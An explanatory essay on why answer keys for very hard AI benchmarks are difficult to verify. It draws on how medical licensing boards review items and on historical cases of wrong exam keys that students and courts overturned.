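# Certifying Benchmark Answer Keys at the Edge of Expert Knowledge

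## What is an answer key, and what makes one hard to certify?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers and outside testers use to compare AI models. They score a model by checking its answers against an answer key, the list of answers that the benchmark's authors take to be right, and reporting the share that match. Schools have graded pupils this way for centuries, on the usually unstated assumption that whoever wrote the key knows the subject better than the pupils do.

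That assumption is doubtful for the hardest current benchmarks. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions collected from specialists in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. It is now commonly used to test the strongest models.

One HLE question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The keyed answer is oganesson, element 118. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, published a review of HLE's chemistry and biology questions and objected to this one. The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes the review at length, including these objections. Physicists have made only five atoms of oganesson, and nobody has measured its properties. Theory predicts that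 it is a solid. Some chemists think it is too reactive to count as noble, and papers that list the terrestrial fractions of the noble gases, including one from 2002, leave it out. The key can still be defended, because oganesson is in the noble-gas column of the periodic table, and if a few artificial atoms count as terrestrial matter at all, nothing else in the column is rarer.

Suppose a model answers radon, the rarest noble gas that occurs in nature, but the keyed answer is oganesson. Phan and colleagues instruct the grader, itself a language model, not to argue for any answer other than the keyed one, so the model gets a zero. A second model with no knowledge of chemistry guesses argon and also gets a zero. A third answers oganesson because it has learned how trick questions tend to work, and it gets the point. Someone who sees only the marks cannot tell whether a zero reflects a gap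 in the model's knowledge or a fault in the key.

### The parts of an item and the ways it can fail

An item is one test question and everything needed to score it. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a corrected edition of HLE, splits each item into the problem (with its image, if it has one), the final answer, and the rationale, which is the author's written solution. It counts a problem as valid if the problem is consistent and contains enough information to determine an answer. A valid answer must have the right value, units and format. The key is the answer that the test's authors score as correct, or the full list of such answers. Benchmark makers seldom revise that list. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found that they freeze it at release and that later benchmarks copy it, errors included.

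A defective item is one that nobody can score fairly as it stands. The clearest examples come from easier tests, where a reader can check them. The examples below are from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, in which Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) searched nine widely used benchmarks for defects.

- A keying error is a wrong keyed answer to a question that has a right one. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, four girls raise money for a carnival: Kim $750, Alexandra $430, Maryam $700 and Sarah $300. That makes $2,180. The key is $2,280, because its author added 400 where Sarah's 300 belonged.
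- An ambiguous item has more than one reasonable reading, and the key fits only one of them. Ezra reads 300 books in an hour, twice as many as Ahmed, and decides to read 150 more. The keyed total of 675 is right if Ahmed goes on reading at half Ezra's pace (450 + 225). If Ahmed stops at 150, the total is 600.
- In a grader error the question and the key are sound and the scoring software fails. One automated grader accepted "$7" as the price of some popsicles and ice cream and rejected "$7.00".
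- A contested item is one on which qualified experts disagree after seeing each other's reasons. MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical board exams, has questions whose answer options lie so close together that choosing between them takes a debate about best practice. Where the debate ends without agreement, the item is contested.

An editor can correct a wrong key, reword an ambiguous question or repair a grader. These fixes don't help with a contested item, because changing the key only shifts credit from one side's answer to the other's. Zhai and colleagues set aside 689 of HLE's 2,500 items as "uncertain", in some cases because their experts could not resolve a disagreement.

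The oganesson item is hard to classify. FutureHouse treated the item's key as wrong. A more lenient reviewer might call the question ambiguous, since "terrestrial matter" may or may not include atoms made in an accelerator. If a chemist who had read every objection still defended the key, the item would be contested. Choosing among these labels requires asking what could settle the disagreement, which varies by subject.

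### What can stand behind a key

In mathematics, the authority is a proof or a calculation, which is the strongest kind because anyone competent can repeat it. It can still fail if the author makes a slip, as in the carnival sum, or solves a slightly different problem from the one on the page. In one GSM8K question, a $20,000 car loses value at a constant rate of 21% a year for three years. The key correctly subtracts $4,200 three times to get $7,400, but Truong and colleagues class it as a keying error because a percentage rate compounds, which makes the answer 20,000 × 0.79³, or about $9,861.

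Answers to questions about the physical world usually depend on measurements, but some quantities have not been measured, such as the properties of oganesson, and others change with place and time. For example, MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, has clinical questions about what is "second most common", and the answer varies by country, institution and year. The key to such a question may have been right when and where its author looked it up.

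Other answers are right because an authority has set them. Another HLE question concerns how long a single-dose ampule stays usable after puncture in a sterile environment. Its author gave one hour as the answer and cited USP <797>, a chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia. FutureHouse read the same chapter and found that the one-hour limit applies only to single-dose vials, so staff must use an ampule immediately. An independent expert agreed. The reviewers suspected that a slide from a pharmacy board meeting had caused the confusion, which would mean the author had relied on a summary of the rule.

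People can also apply a sound rule badly. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an automated audit of MedCalc, a benchmark whose answer keys are medical scores calculated for patients. The audit flagged 40 of the 55 different scoring questions in the test set. In some cases the key's makers had extracted the wrong facts, in others they had combined the right facts incorrectly, and some questions couldn't be answered from the information given. For the unanswerable questions, the paper proposes a new key, "N/A", so that a model earns credit for declining to answer.

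An answer key is hard to certify when it depends on a convention the question doesn't state. One MMLU question asks for the factors of 36 − 9x², and three of its four options multiply out to that expression. The keyed option, 9(2 − x)(2 + x), is the only correct one under the classroom convention of factoring completely, which the question doesn't mention.

Published literature can be weaker support for an answer key than it looks. One HLE item is about what observers have recorded adult snakeflies, a small order of predatory insects, eating. The key is nectar, and the rationale refers to several papers without making them easy to find. FutureHouse's reviewers found reports of nectar feeding in related insects, and a study of stomach contents that turned up aphids and occasionally pollen, but nothing on snakeflies and nectar. They conceded that the cited work might exist. Because the question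 is about records, a single obscure paper would vindicate the key, and no failed search can rule one out, though the item's author could end the dispute by producing the paper.

When nothing else can settle an answer, the key has to rest on expert agreement, which depends on which experts are asked. ThaiExam, a benchmark assembled from Thai school and professional exams, has an item about a doctor who is running to an emergency when the national anthem starts and everyone should stand still. The keyed answer is to keep running, but by a route where nobody will see. According to the explanation in *Fantastic Bugs*, running straight there is morally best, and the key reflects the exam provider's usual emphasis on outward conformity. Agreement also depends on how it is counted. In a health-related part of HLE, Phan and colleagues put expert disagreement with the key at about 18%, or 25% if a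 single dissenting reviewer is enough to flag an item.

### Why hard questions are hard to check

Anyone who doubts the carnival sum can redo it in a minute. Two other benchmarks show how quickly this kind of check becomes impossible as questions get harder.

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and colleagues released it in November 2023. According to the leaderboard site Steel.dev, experts with PhDs in the relevant field score 65% on it, while skilled people from outside the field score only 34%, even after half an hour or more on the open web.

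FrontierMath is a collection of 338 original problems, most of them unpublished, that mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest ones take several days.

The GPQA figures show that a second opinion may settle little. A layperson with a search engine can't check the answers, so a question writer needs another specialist in the same narrow field. That specialist will disagree with the key about a third of the time. Discounting identified mistakes raises the experts' score to 74%, but about a quarter of their answers still differ from the key. In each of those cases, the question writer learns that the key or the specialist is wrong, but not which.

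Certifying an answer key also takes a lot of expert time. Assuming five hours per problem, solving every FrontierMath problem once would take about 1,700 hours of specialist work, and no single specialist could do all of it. HLE has several times as many questions, and its organisers told reviewers that they need not verify the full accuracy of a rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes. Reviewers working this way can catch a badly posed question but will rarely catch a subtle mistake in the answer.

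Difficulty also hides errors in the key. When every strong test-taker disagrees with the key on an easy test, people suspect the key, but on a test that almost everyone fails, the same disagreement looks like proof of a good hard question. HLE's procedure made this problem worse through adversarial filtering, which keeps only questions that current AI models answer differently from the key. A hard question with a correct key can pass this filter, but so can an easy question with a wrong key, because a model that knows the subject will give the correct answer and so disagree with the key.

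Finally, the checker may know less than the test-taker. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, all of which experts had vetted. People then had to check the flags, and the corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the audit had addressed "small but critical errors" in 42% of the original problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% or better at every difficulty level on the corrected set. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on the 198 hardest GPQA questions. If a model this strong disputes a key, the person who has to settle the dispute may be worse at chemistry or mathematics than the model. Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided,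 but experiments on these methods also need a key to determine who was right.

### What licensing exams are for, and what frontier benchmarks are for

Professional examiners have far more practice at defending answer keys than AI researchers have, but they write them for a different purpose. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) describes a licence as a government agency's permission to work in an occupation. It cites estimates that the United States has more than 1,100 licensed professions, covering about 30% of the workforce. Licensing exams are meant to protect the public by having candidates show minimum competence, so examiners start from what people need to practise at entry level. That knowledge is mostly settled. Thousands of working nurses or engineers already have it, and any of them could check a question.

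The exam ends in a pass or fail decision, and testing specialists call the line between the two the cut score. HumRRO (2019), a research organisation that advises testing programmes, defines it as the minimum score required to pass and ties it to the purpose of the exam. *Testing in Certification Licensure Settings* describes it as the lowest score that counts as minimal evidence of performance worthy of the credential. A board must be able to defend this line to the people who fall just below it, in court if necessary. A contested item makes the line harder to defend, because a competent candidate could choose either answer. The board can replace the item with another question about ordinary practice without making the exam worse.

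Frontier benchmark scores rank models and track progress, and they have no pass mark. A question that every leading model answers correctly no longer separates them, so authors look for questions that almost nobody can answer. These questions are further from settled knowledge, and fewer people can check their answers. Authors also cannot drop disputed questions as freely as an exam board can, because some are disputed for the same reason they are hard.

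Response data is also less useful for finding faulty questions in benchmarks than in human exams. Truong and colleagues note that human exams typically yield responses from thousands or tens of thousands of candidates with varied backgrounds, enough for a faulty question to stand out in the statistics. Benchmarks often have results from fewer than 100 models, many of which have similar training data and designs, so they may make the same mistakes.

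## How do licensing boards check a question and its key?

A licensing board gets response data on a question only after experts have written it, edited it and voted on it. The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) follows this sequence. State medical boards require new doctors to pass it before they practise unsupervised, and the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) runs it with the Federation of State Medical Boards. *Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* gives the fullest account of how its questions are developed. It dates from 2009, but the steps NBME describes today follow the same order.

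*NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021) includes a sample question that illustrates the thousands in the exam's pool. A 32-year-old man has been getting weaker in his arms and legs for four days, and he had a respiratory infection ten days ago. His breathing is fast and shallow, both sides of his face are weak, his sensation is normal and his tendon reflexes are gone. The question asks for the most likely diagnosis, and the key is Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The wrong options, which examiners call distractors, are acute disseminated encephalomyelitis, myasthenia gravis, poliomyelitis and polymyositis.

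### From the job to a first draft

Before anyone writes a question, the exam's makers decide what to test using a practice analysis, a study of the tasks that people in the occupation perform and the knowledge those tasks require. *A Checklist Evaluating Credentialing Testing Programs* (Cizek, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) calls this best practice for licensing exams and notes that boards typically repeat it at regular intervals. The results go into a blueprint, which sets how many questions each topic gets. In one example from Billings and colleagues, a cardiovascular exam has ten questions on ischaemic heart disease, six on hypertension and two on diastolic heart failure. USMLE committees compare their pool of questions with what the exam needs and assign new ones where the pool has too few.

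New USMLE writers attend a workshop lasting several days, then write about 50 items a year in their own field for a small honorarium. NBME staff check that each item has arrived complete, with its key, content codes and any pictures. The 2009 account does not list a published reference among the required parts. A reference would give later reviewers something definite to check, as the pharmacopeia chapter did for HLE's ampule question. HLE writers must also supply a written rationale, so the formal requirements at this stage are stricter for them than for USMLE writers. The USMLE relies more on the steps that follow.

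An editor rewrites the draft for clarity and returns it to the author, who confirms the key a second time. If the two cannot agree on the wording, both versions go to the committee.

### One best answer, with the options covered

NBME now uses only one-best-answer items. The key has to be better than every other option, but the distractors don't have to be wholly false. In the sample question, according to Billings and colleagues, experts would agree that Guillain–Barré is the most likely diagnosis and that each of the other four is somewhat likely. The options lie on a single scale of likelihood, and the candidate picks the most likely one.

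The writer of a one-best-answer item only has to be sure that the keyed answer is better than the four or so alternatives listed, whereas the writer of an open-ended question, such as a FrontierMath problem, has to be sure that no other answer is correct.

NBME also used to set true-false items, in which candidates marked every statement that was true. One flawed example says that the incidence of cystic fibrosis is 1 in 2,000. An expert would want to know in which country and in which ethnic groups. Billings and colleagues report that reviewers often changed the key to such items, and rewrote or discarded the items far more often than those in other formats. The writers had a particular case in mind, but their colleagues found exceptions to the statements as worded.

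To test whether a one-best-answer item is focused enough, the writer covers the options and tries to answer from the case and the question alone. Someone who knows the subject should usually be able to do it. The sample question passes because a neurologist can name the syndrome without seeing the options. "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?" fails, and its options, which concern heredity, pain, sex and treatment, are too different to rank on one scale.

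Covering the options can also expose a wrong key. If a specialist who can't see the options gives a diagnosis that differs from the key, either the specialist or the question writer has made a mistake, and they can find out which before any candidate sees the question.

### The committee and the pretest

The writing committee meets for three days. Each author reads his or her items aloud, and the committee accepts, rewrites or deletes them. It typically accepts at least 90%. This may be because the authors and editors have already fixed most of the faults, or because colleagues are reluctant to reject each other's work. The 2009 account doesn't mention members answering the question before they learn the key. Someone who has already seen "Guillain–Barré" only needs to ask whether it is defensible, which is an easier test for a wrong key to pass.

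The blind answers come from pretesting, in which NBME puts accepted items into live exams without scoring them. Candidates don't know which items are unscored, so they have good reason to try on all of them. At least 200 people answer each unscored item. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Why does the USMLE use experimental items?* (2020), an explainer on a medical-education blog, puts the number of test-takers per item between a few hundred and a couple of thousand, and says that unscored items make up as much as 25% of some exam forms.

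Statisticians then calculate two figures for each item. Item difficulty is the share of candidates who answered correctly:

p = number correct / number who answered

Examiners call this the p-value, and a high p-value means the item is easy. It is unrelated to the p-value of a significance test.

Discrimination measures whether candidates who know more are likelier to get the item right. The usual index is the point-biserial correlation between choosing an option and scoring well on the exam as a whole:

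r = (M₁ − M) / s × √(p / (1 − p))

M₁ is the mean exam score of the candidates who chose the option, M is the mean score of all candidates, s is the standard deviation of all scores, and p is the share who chose the option. (Many textbooks instead use M₀, the mean score of those who did not choose the option, in the equivalent formula (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p)).) The index runs from −1 to +1. In a sound item, it should be positive for the key and negative for the distractors.

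An interdisciplinary review committee generally considers a USMLE item for scoring only if more than 30% and less than 97% of examinees answered it correctly in pretesting, and if stronger examinees did better on it than weaker ones (positive discrimination). The committee can approve the item, change it slightly and pretest it again, return it to the writing committee for a larger revision, or delete it.

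### A suspicious item

The American Board of Ophthalmology's *The Science of Testing* (2018) describes an item with worrying statistics. The key is A, but only 30% of candidates chose it. Half chose B, and they tended to score high on the rest of the exam. Another 10% chose C, and 10% chose D. To illustrate the arithmetic with invented scores, suppose 200 candidates took the exam, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10.

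| Option | Candidates | Share | Their mean exam score | Point-biserial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (key) | 60 | 30% | 67 | −0.20 |
| B | 100 | 50% | 74 | +0.40 |
| C | 20 | 10% | 65 | −0.17 |
| D | 20 | 10% | 64 | −0.20 |

The discrimination for A is (67 − 70)/10 × √(0.30/0.70) = −0.3 × 0.65, or about −0.20. For B it is (74 − 70)/10 × √(0.50/0.50), or +0.40. Candidates who chose A, the keyed answer, did worse than average, while those who chose B did better. With B as the key, the item would have a difficulty of 50% and a discrimination of +0.40, and its statistics would not prompt a review.

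It is tempting to change the key on the spot. The American Board of Ophthalmology does not allow that. Its statistician sends the item to one or more ophthalmologists, who read it with particular attention to B. They might reach any of these conclusions:

- B is right and A is wrong. The author slipped, or the recommended treatment has changed since. The board rekeys the item to B.
- Both answers are defensible, so rekeying would not help. On a scored exam this board gives credit for either answer. A pretest item can go back for rewriting.
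- A is right after all. Half the candidates, and the better half, believe something false or have misread the question. The key stays, and the reviewers look for wording that may have misled people.

The table is the same in all three cases. The board can use it to find which item to reread, but only someone who knows ophthalmology can identify what is wrong with that item.

Some items leave more to the expert's judgment than others. Billings and colleagues show one in which 2% of candidates chose the keyed option, B, while 76% chose C, including 91% of the top quarter. They say C is "almost certainly" the correct answer but still want a content expert to confirm it. Two of their other examples have the same difficulty, 34%, and the same discrimination, +0.30, but only one is suspicious, because 44% of the top quarter chose the same distractor. In the other, each popular distractor drew more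 weak candidates than strong ones, as it should. An item can therefore have acceptable difficulty and discrimination even when it has a second correct answer, so a reviewer needs the full breakdown of responses to find the problem.

The guide makes an error in its example of an item with two right answers. In that example, 40% of the top quarter of candidates and 26% of the bottom quarter chose the keyed option. Those shares point to a positive discrimination, but the guide prints −0.09. Its advice that two options may both be right when both attract the better candidates still applies, because another option drew 43% of the top quarter and 36% of the bottom quarter.

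### After the exam

Boards repeat the analysis once an item has counted towards people's scores. The American Board of Ophthalmology calls this step key validation and says it rarely finds a flawed item, since each has already been through several rounds of expert review. It still finds some, partly because medical practice can change in the few months between the last review and the exam. Licensing and certifying exams also treat a contested item as defective. For example, in a notice about its online Quarterly Questions, the American Board of Ophthalmology (2019) listed a "debatable or controversial" answer among the flaws that take an item out of scoring.

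Checking the scoring does not check the key. According to USMLE's *Score Rechecks*, two independent systems score every exam in parallel, candidates can pay for a recheck, and no recheck has ever changed a score. But nobody rereads the questions during a recheck. If the key to the Guillain–Barré item were wrong, both systems would apply it and produce the same wrong score. The recheck record is therefore good evidence that the USMLE adds up marks correctly, but it provides no evidence about whether the keys are right.

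A scored USMLE item comes up for review again after three years, so a committee rereads about a third of the scored pool every year. USMLE (2024) tells students that staff also revise or discard questions between reviews as practice guidelines change. Billings and colleagues suggest that a sharp shift in an item's difficulty or discrimination from one year to the next may mean its medical content is out of date. The item may also have leaked, or schools may have stopped teaching the topic, so someone has to read the item to find out which.

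### What the testing standards require

In the United States, the main reference is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by AERA, APA and NCME, which are associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists. The 2014 edition is still current. In June 2024, AERA announced the committee preparing the next edition, which has a co-chair from NBME (*Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). The new edition is likely to cover artificial intelligence in more depth. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24 of members' 66 suggestions for new topics mentioned AI or automation, though only about 4% of the members contacted sent usable replies.

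Cizek and colleagues turned the 2014 *Standards* and three related codes into a checklist for licensing and certification exams. Under the checklist, a programme should document how it developed its items and who wrote them. It should review the items through a rigorous, documented process, record the reviewers' qualifications, and try the items out on people like the intended candidates under realistic conditions. It should report the items' difficulty and discrimination. It should also have written procedures for monitoring scoring accuracy and for finding and correcting errors, and should promptly correct any error that affects what a score means.

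ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for organisations that certify people's competence. ISO (2026) published its third edition in March 2026, replacing the 2012 edition. The 2012 text, which the Bahamian standards bureau circulated as *DBNS ISO/IEC 17024:2012* (2022), requires these organisations to carry out a practice analysis and keep their exams comparable in content and difficulty. They must also document and use suitable methods, such as keeping statistics, to reconfirm at set intervals that each exam is fair, valid and reliable, and they must correct every deficiency they identify. They must keep enough information to trace a decision if a candidate appeals. The draft of the third edition, ISO (2025), repeats the clause on statistics word for word and adds rules for organisations that use AI in certification. One rule requires subject experts to validate what the AI produces,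 just as experts must already confirm the results of item statistics.

These rules cover procedure, and neither the checklist nor the set of ISO clauses sets a maximum key error rate. Cizek and colleagues warn that a programme can meet every point on their list and still fall short of acceptable quality. The USMLE's published accounts describe its checks in detail but don't report how many keys they have overturned. The case for trusting its keys rests on the number of qualified people who have read each question and on the candidates' answers.

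### Where the statistics stop working

Candidates' answers help only if there are enough of them. Suppose a sound item has a true discrimination of +0.20. The measured figure will fall below zero by chance for about one such item in 450 with 200 candidates, and about one in five with 20. On a test the size of HLE, with 2,500 questions, the one-in-five rate would produce about 500 false alarms, each needing a specialist's time. Small samples also hide real errors. If the −0.20 in the table above had come from only 30 people, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.52 to +0.17, and the key could easily be correct.

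A large sample does not help when the best candidates share a misconception. The point-biserial is useful because someone with a high total score usually knows the answer to this question too. But if the strongest candidates all learned the same wrong rule, a correct key will produce exactly the pattern in the table, with a negative point-biserial for the key and a positive one for the popular wrong answer. Reviewers can still recognize that the key is correct, provided they don't believe the wrong rule themselves.

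The problem is worse when the question's author shares the candidates' misconception. If the best-prepared pharmacists had all studied the misleading slide that may lie behind HLE's ampule key, most of them would answer "one hour". The question would then show acceptable difficulty and strong positive discrimination despite its wrong key, and no statistician would send it for review.

The figures also mean little when almost everyone misses the question. If 2% of 200 candidates choose the key, the discrimination depends on four people. If those four average one standard deviation above the mean, the index is +0.14, and if they average one below, it is −0.14, so a couple of lucky guesses can decide the sign. A wrong key is still easy to spot if the other candidates agree on one alternative, as the 76% did in the NBME example. If their answers are scattered, the data fit a wrong key and a very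 hard question with a correct key equally well. Billings and colleagues regard any item with a p below 30% as giving little information about the candidates as a group.

All of these difficulties apply to frontier questions. At five hours a problem, having 200 mathematicians attempt each of FrontierMath's 338 problems would take 338,000 hours, or about 170 years of full-time work. For many of the problems, fewer than 200 people in the world may be qualified to try.

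AI models could supply more answers, but they tend to share mistakes, and specialists in a narrow field who trained in the same few departments may too. People who write hard questions also deliberately look for cases where the obvious answer is wrong. When such a question works, well-informed people who know the usual rule but miss the exception get it wrong, which produces the same statistics as a wrong key.

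HLE uses adversarial filtering to select questions that AI models miss. The USMLE requires a question's p, the share of examinees who answer it correctly, to be above 30%. If examinees had answered an HLE question as the models did, it would have failed that requirement.

On easier benchmarks, where models get most questions right, the same statistics computed from AI models' answers turn up real errors. Hard benchmarks also become easier as models improve, and most of their questions then start to produce usable data, except those that the best models still miss. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on the 198 hardest GPQA questions, so it disagrees with the key on about seven. If other leading models give the same answers as Astra on those seven, the keys may be wrong or the models may share a mistake. A chemist, physicist or biologist has to work through each question to find out.

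## What happens when an exam's key turns out to be wrong?

Some wrong keys pass every check and are found only after candidates have their results. The examiners must then establish the right answer and decide whose marks to change. They can change the key, accept more than one answer, drop the item from scoring, or give everyone credit for it.

### Who gains and who loses

Suppose a test has ten items and a pass mark of 7, or 70%. The keyed answer to the last item is A, but someone later shows that B is right. Ann, Ben and Cara each answered six of the other nine items correctly. On the last item, Ann chose A, Ben chose B and Cara chose C.

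| What the examiners do | Ann (A) | Ben (B) | Cara (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old key | 7/10, passes | 6/10, fails | 6/10, fails |
| Change the key to B | 6/10, fails | 7/10, passes | 6/10, fails |
| Accept A and B | 7/10, passes | 7/10, passes | 6/10, fails |
| Drop the item, keep the mark at 70% | 6/9, fails | 6/9, fails | 6/9, fails |
| Give everyone credit | 7/10, passes | 7/10, passes | 7/10, passes |

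Ben has the best claim to a pass because he knew the answer, but he still fails if the examiners drop the item and hold the pass mark at 70%. If they instead lower the mark from 7 to 6, all three candidates pass, just as they would if everyone received credit for the item.

Examiners can change the key if it contains a plain keying error, or accept two answers if the question has two reasonable readings. If no option is right, they can only drop the question or credit everyone. India's Staff Selection Commission credited everyone on 22 questions in a 2024 recruitment exam, awarding what the Delhi High Court (2026) called "bonus marks".

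Examiners also dislike taking marks away. Li (2003) reported in *PSAT scores raised to fix error* that when the College Board dropped a flawed question from the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT college admissions test, it raised nearly 500,000 scores and lowered none. This works when raising one candidate's score doesn't harm the others, but when candidates compete for a fixed number of places, anyone who gains a place takes it from someone else.

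### Test-takers find the errors

The October 1980 PSAT included a question about two pyramids, one with a triangular base and one with a square base, whose triangular faces were all equilateral and the same size. Students had to find how many faces the new solid would have if the pyramids were joined at a triangular face. The pyramids have nine faces between them and the join hides two, so the keyed answer was seven.

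Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, saw that the answer is five. Neighbouring faces of the triangular pyramid meet at about 70.5°, and neighbouring triangular faces of the square one meet at about 109.5°. These angles add up to 180°, so on each side of the join, a triangle from one pyramid lies in the same plane as a triangle from the other, and the two form a single face. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the exam, changed almost 250,000 scores. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer*, a graduate student then proved that a third answer was also correct, but ETS refused to give credit for it.

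Almost 830,000 people had answered the question. Wainer (1981) examined their responses in *Pyramid Power* and concluded that even a detailed statistical analysis would not have exposed the mistake. The likely reason is that many of the best candidates did the same subtraction as the question's author.

Lowen could check the question because New York had recently passed a "truth in testing" law, which let candidates obtain the scored questions and their keys. According to an account reproduced on GeoGebra, a mathematics teaching site, the law exposed two errors within a week of each other in March 1981. The other was in an SAT question that asked which row of numbers contained the square of one integer and the cube of a different one. The keyed answer was the row with 9 and 8. Michael Galligan, a New York student, pointed out that a row with 4 and 8 also works, because 4 is the square of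 −2. According to Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT*, ETS rescored the question, and 20,000 of New York State's 87,000 scores rose by an average of 10 points. Between 40 and 50 more students won state scholarships.

A year later the SAT had an item with no correct option. Candidates had to say how many revolutions a small circle makes when it rolls once around a circle with three times its circumference. The key was 3, but the centre of the small circle travels a path four times as long as that circle's circumference, so the answer is 4. Three students spotted the error independently. The College Board dropped the item and rescored 300,000 tests, according to Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982). Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers (1983), in *Was There One Distractor Too Many?*, found that the question could be considered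 ambiguous because it did not specify a frame of reference. To an observer who turns with the line joining the two centres, the small circle makes three revolutions. Candidates who chose 3 could therefore defend their answer, but they received no credit for it because the item was dropped.

Disclosure still turns up errors. In 2019, a San Francisco tutor and a student found an SAT mathematics question whose key left out some of the correct answers, according to reports relayed by the tutoring company Applerouth (2019). They were reviewing the student's answers, which the College Board sells for some test dates.

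Examiners can't safely reuse an item once it is published, which matters a great deal to boards that draw on the same pool every year. A candidate who failed the clinical part of South Korea's medical licensing exam by 0.1 point sued to see the scoring criteria. Financial News (2026) reported that a Seoul court refused because it gave more weight to keeping the test fair and able to separate candidates than to disclosure. Similarly, if benchmark authors publish their keys, outsiders can look for mistakes, but developers can also train models on the answers.

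### Who decides

ETS ruled on challenges to its own questions. It could hardly reject Lowen's, since anyone could check his geometry with two cardboard pyramids. Disputes that are harder to settle often go to court.

In November 2021 a biology question in South Korea's college entrance exam set conditions that contradicted each other, and candidates who used all of them arrived at a negative number of animals. The Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation, which sets the exam, stood by its keyed answer, choice 5. The Asia Business Daily's *Contradictory but Hard to Understand* describes the expert opinions in the court's ruling. One expert withheld judgment because the question contained an error. The other 15 acknowledged the contradiction but thought choice 5 was still the best option, partly because candidates were unlikely to use the offending condition during the exam.

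Choi reported in *Court Cancels Decision on Correct Answer for CSAT Life Science II Question* that 92 test-takers sued and the Seoul Administrative Court cancelled the key because an animal population cannot be negative. The judges did not need to know more biology than the 15 experts they overruled. Both sides accepted that the question was flawed but disagreed about whether it was fair to candidates who had noticed the flaw.

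The institute then declared that there was no correct answer and marked everyone correct, Han reports in *Life Science II 'No Correct Answer', All Marked Correct*. This hurt candidates who already had the point. Korean universities look at standard scores, which measure how far a candidate is from the average, and crediting everyone raises the average. The Asia Business Daily's *Court Cancels Correct Answer for Life Science II* estimates that these candidates' standard scores fall by perhaps one point.

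A dispute over India's 2024 medical entrance exam, NEET-UG, called for specialists. The question, as printed by NDTV, asked candidates to judge two statements. The first was that atoms are electrically neutral because they contain equal numbers of positive and negative charges. The second was that atoms of each element are stable and emit their characteristic spectrum. Radioactive atoms are not stable, so the testing agency's original key was option 4, which calls only the first statement correct. The agency later also credited option 2, which calls both correct, because an older school textbook supported it.

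The question came up while the Supreme Court was hearing petitions about a leaked exam paper. On 22 July the judges asked the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi to form a panel of three experts and report, preferably by noon the next day (The Hitavada, *Pleas related to row over NEET-UG*). The panel unanimously chose option 4 (Saxena, 2024, *'There Is Only One Correct Answer', IIT Delhi Experts to SC*). The court told the agency to recalculate the results on that basis and rejected a plea from a candidate with a perfect score to accept both answers (Careers360, *NEET-UG 2024*). More than 400,000 candidates were affected, according to The Hindu's *NEET-UG 2024* (2024).

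Some candidates had skipped the question because they feared losing a mark for a wrong answer. The better informed among them may have noticed that the textbook contradicted the physics. Neither accepting both answers nor accepting only one helped the candidates who had skipped.

Indian courts have sometimes asked two outside bodies, instead of one, to review disputed answer keys. In *Guru Nanak Dev University v. Saumil Garg & Others*, a national school board and the University of Delhi agreed that eight keys were wrong but disagreed about two others. If the judges had consulted only one body, they could not have told those two apart from the clear errors.

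### The presumption that the key is right

Indian judges presume that a published key is correct, because few exams would ever end if every disappointed candidate could challenge the key in court. The leading case began with the 1982 entrance test for seven medical colleges in Uttar Pradesh, which drew about 20,000 applications for 779 seats. Students who were not admitted challenged three keys.

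One question asked for the net gain of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, when a cell breaks down sugar by glycolysis. The key was 8, but the students answered 2, which was also the answer in their textbooks. The university's expert told the court that the answer was 4. Another question asked, in English, who proposed the theory of electrolytic dissociation, and the key, Arrhenius, was right. The Hindi version left out the word for "dissociation", so it was about electrolysis and the answer was Faraday. The remaining question asked which substance was not present in free form when life began. The key was ammonia, but the answer based on the textbooks was oxygen.

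In *Kanpur University v. Samir Gupta*, Chief Justice Chandrachud (1983) held that an answer key stands unless a challenger clearly demonstrates that it is wrong. The key's answer must be one that "no reasonable body of men well-versed in the particular subject" would accept. The students won because the textbooks left no doubt that the key was wrong. The university had exposed itself to the challenge by publishing the key, but Chandrachud rejected secrecy as a solution because students would then have suffered the same injustice without knowing it. He called for a system to check the keys that question-setters supply and for the prompt exclusion of suspect questions.

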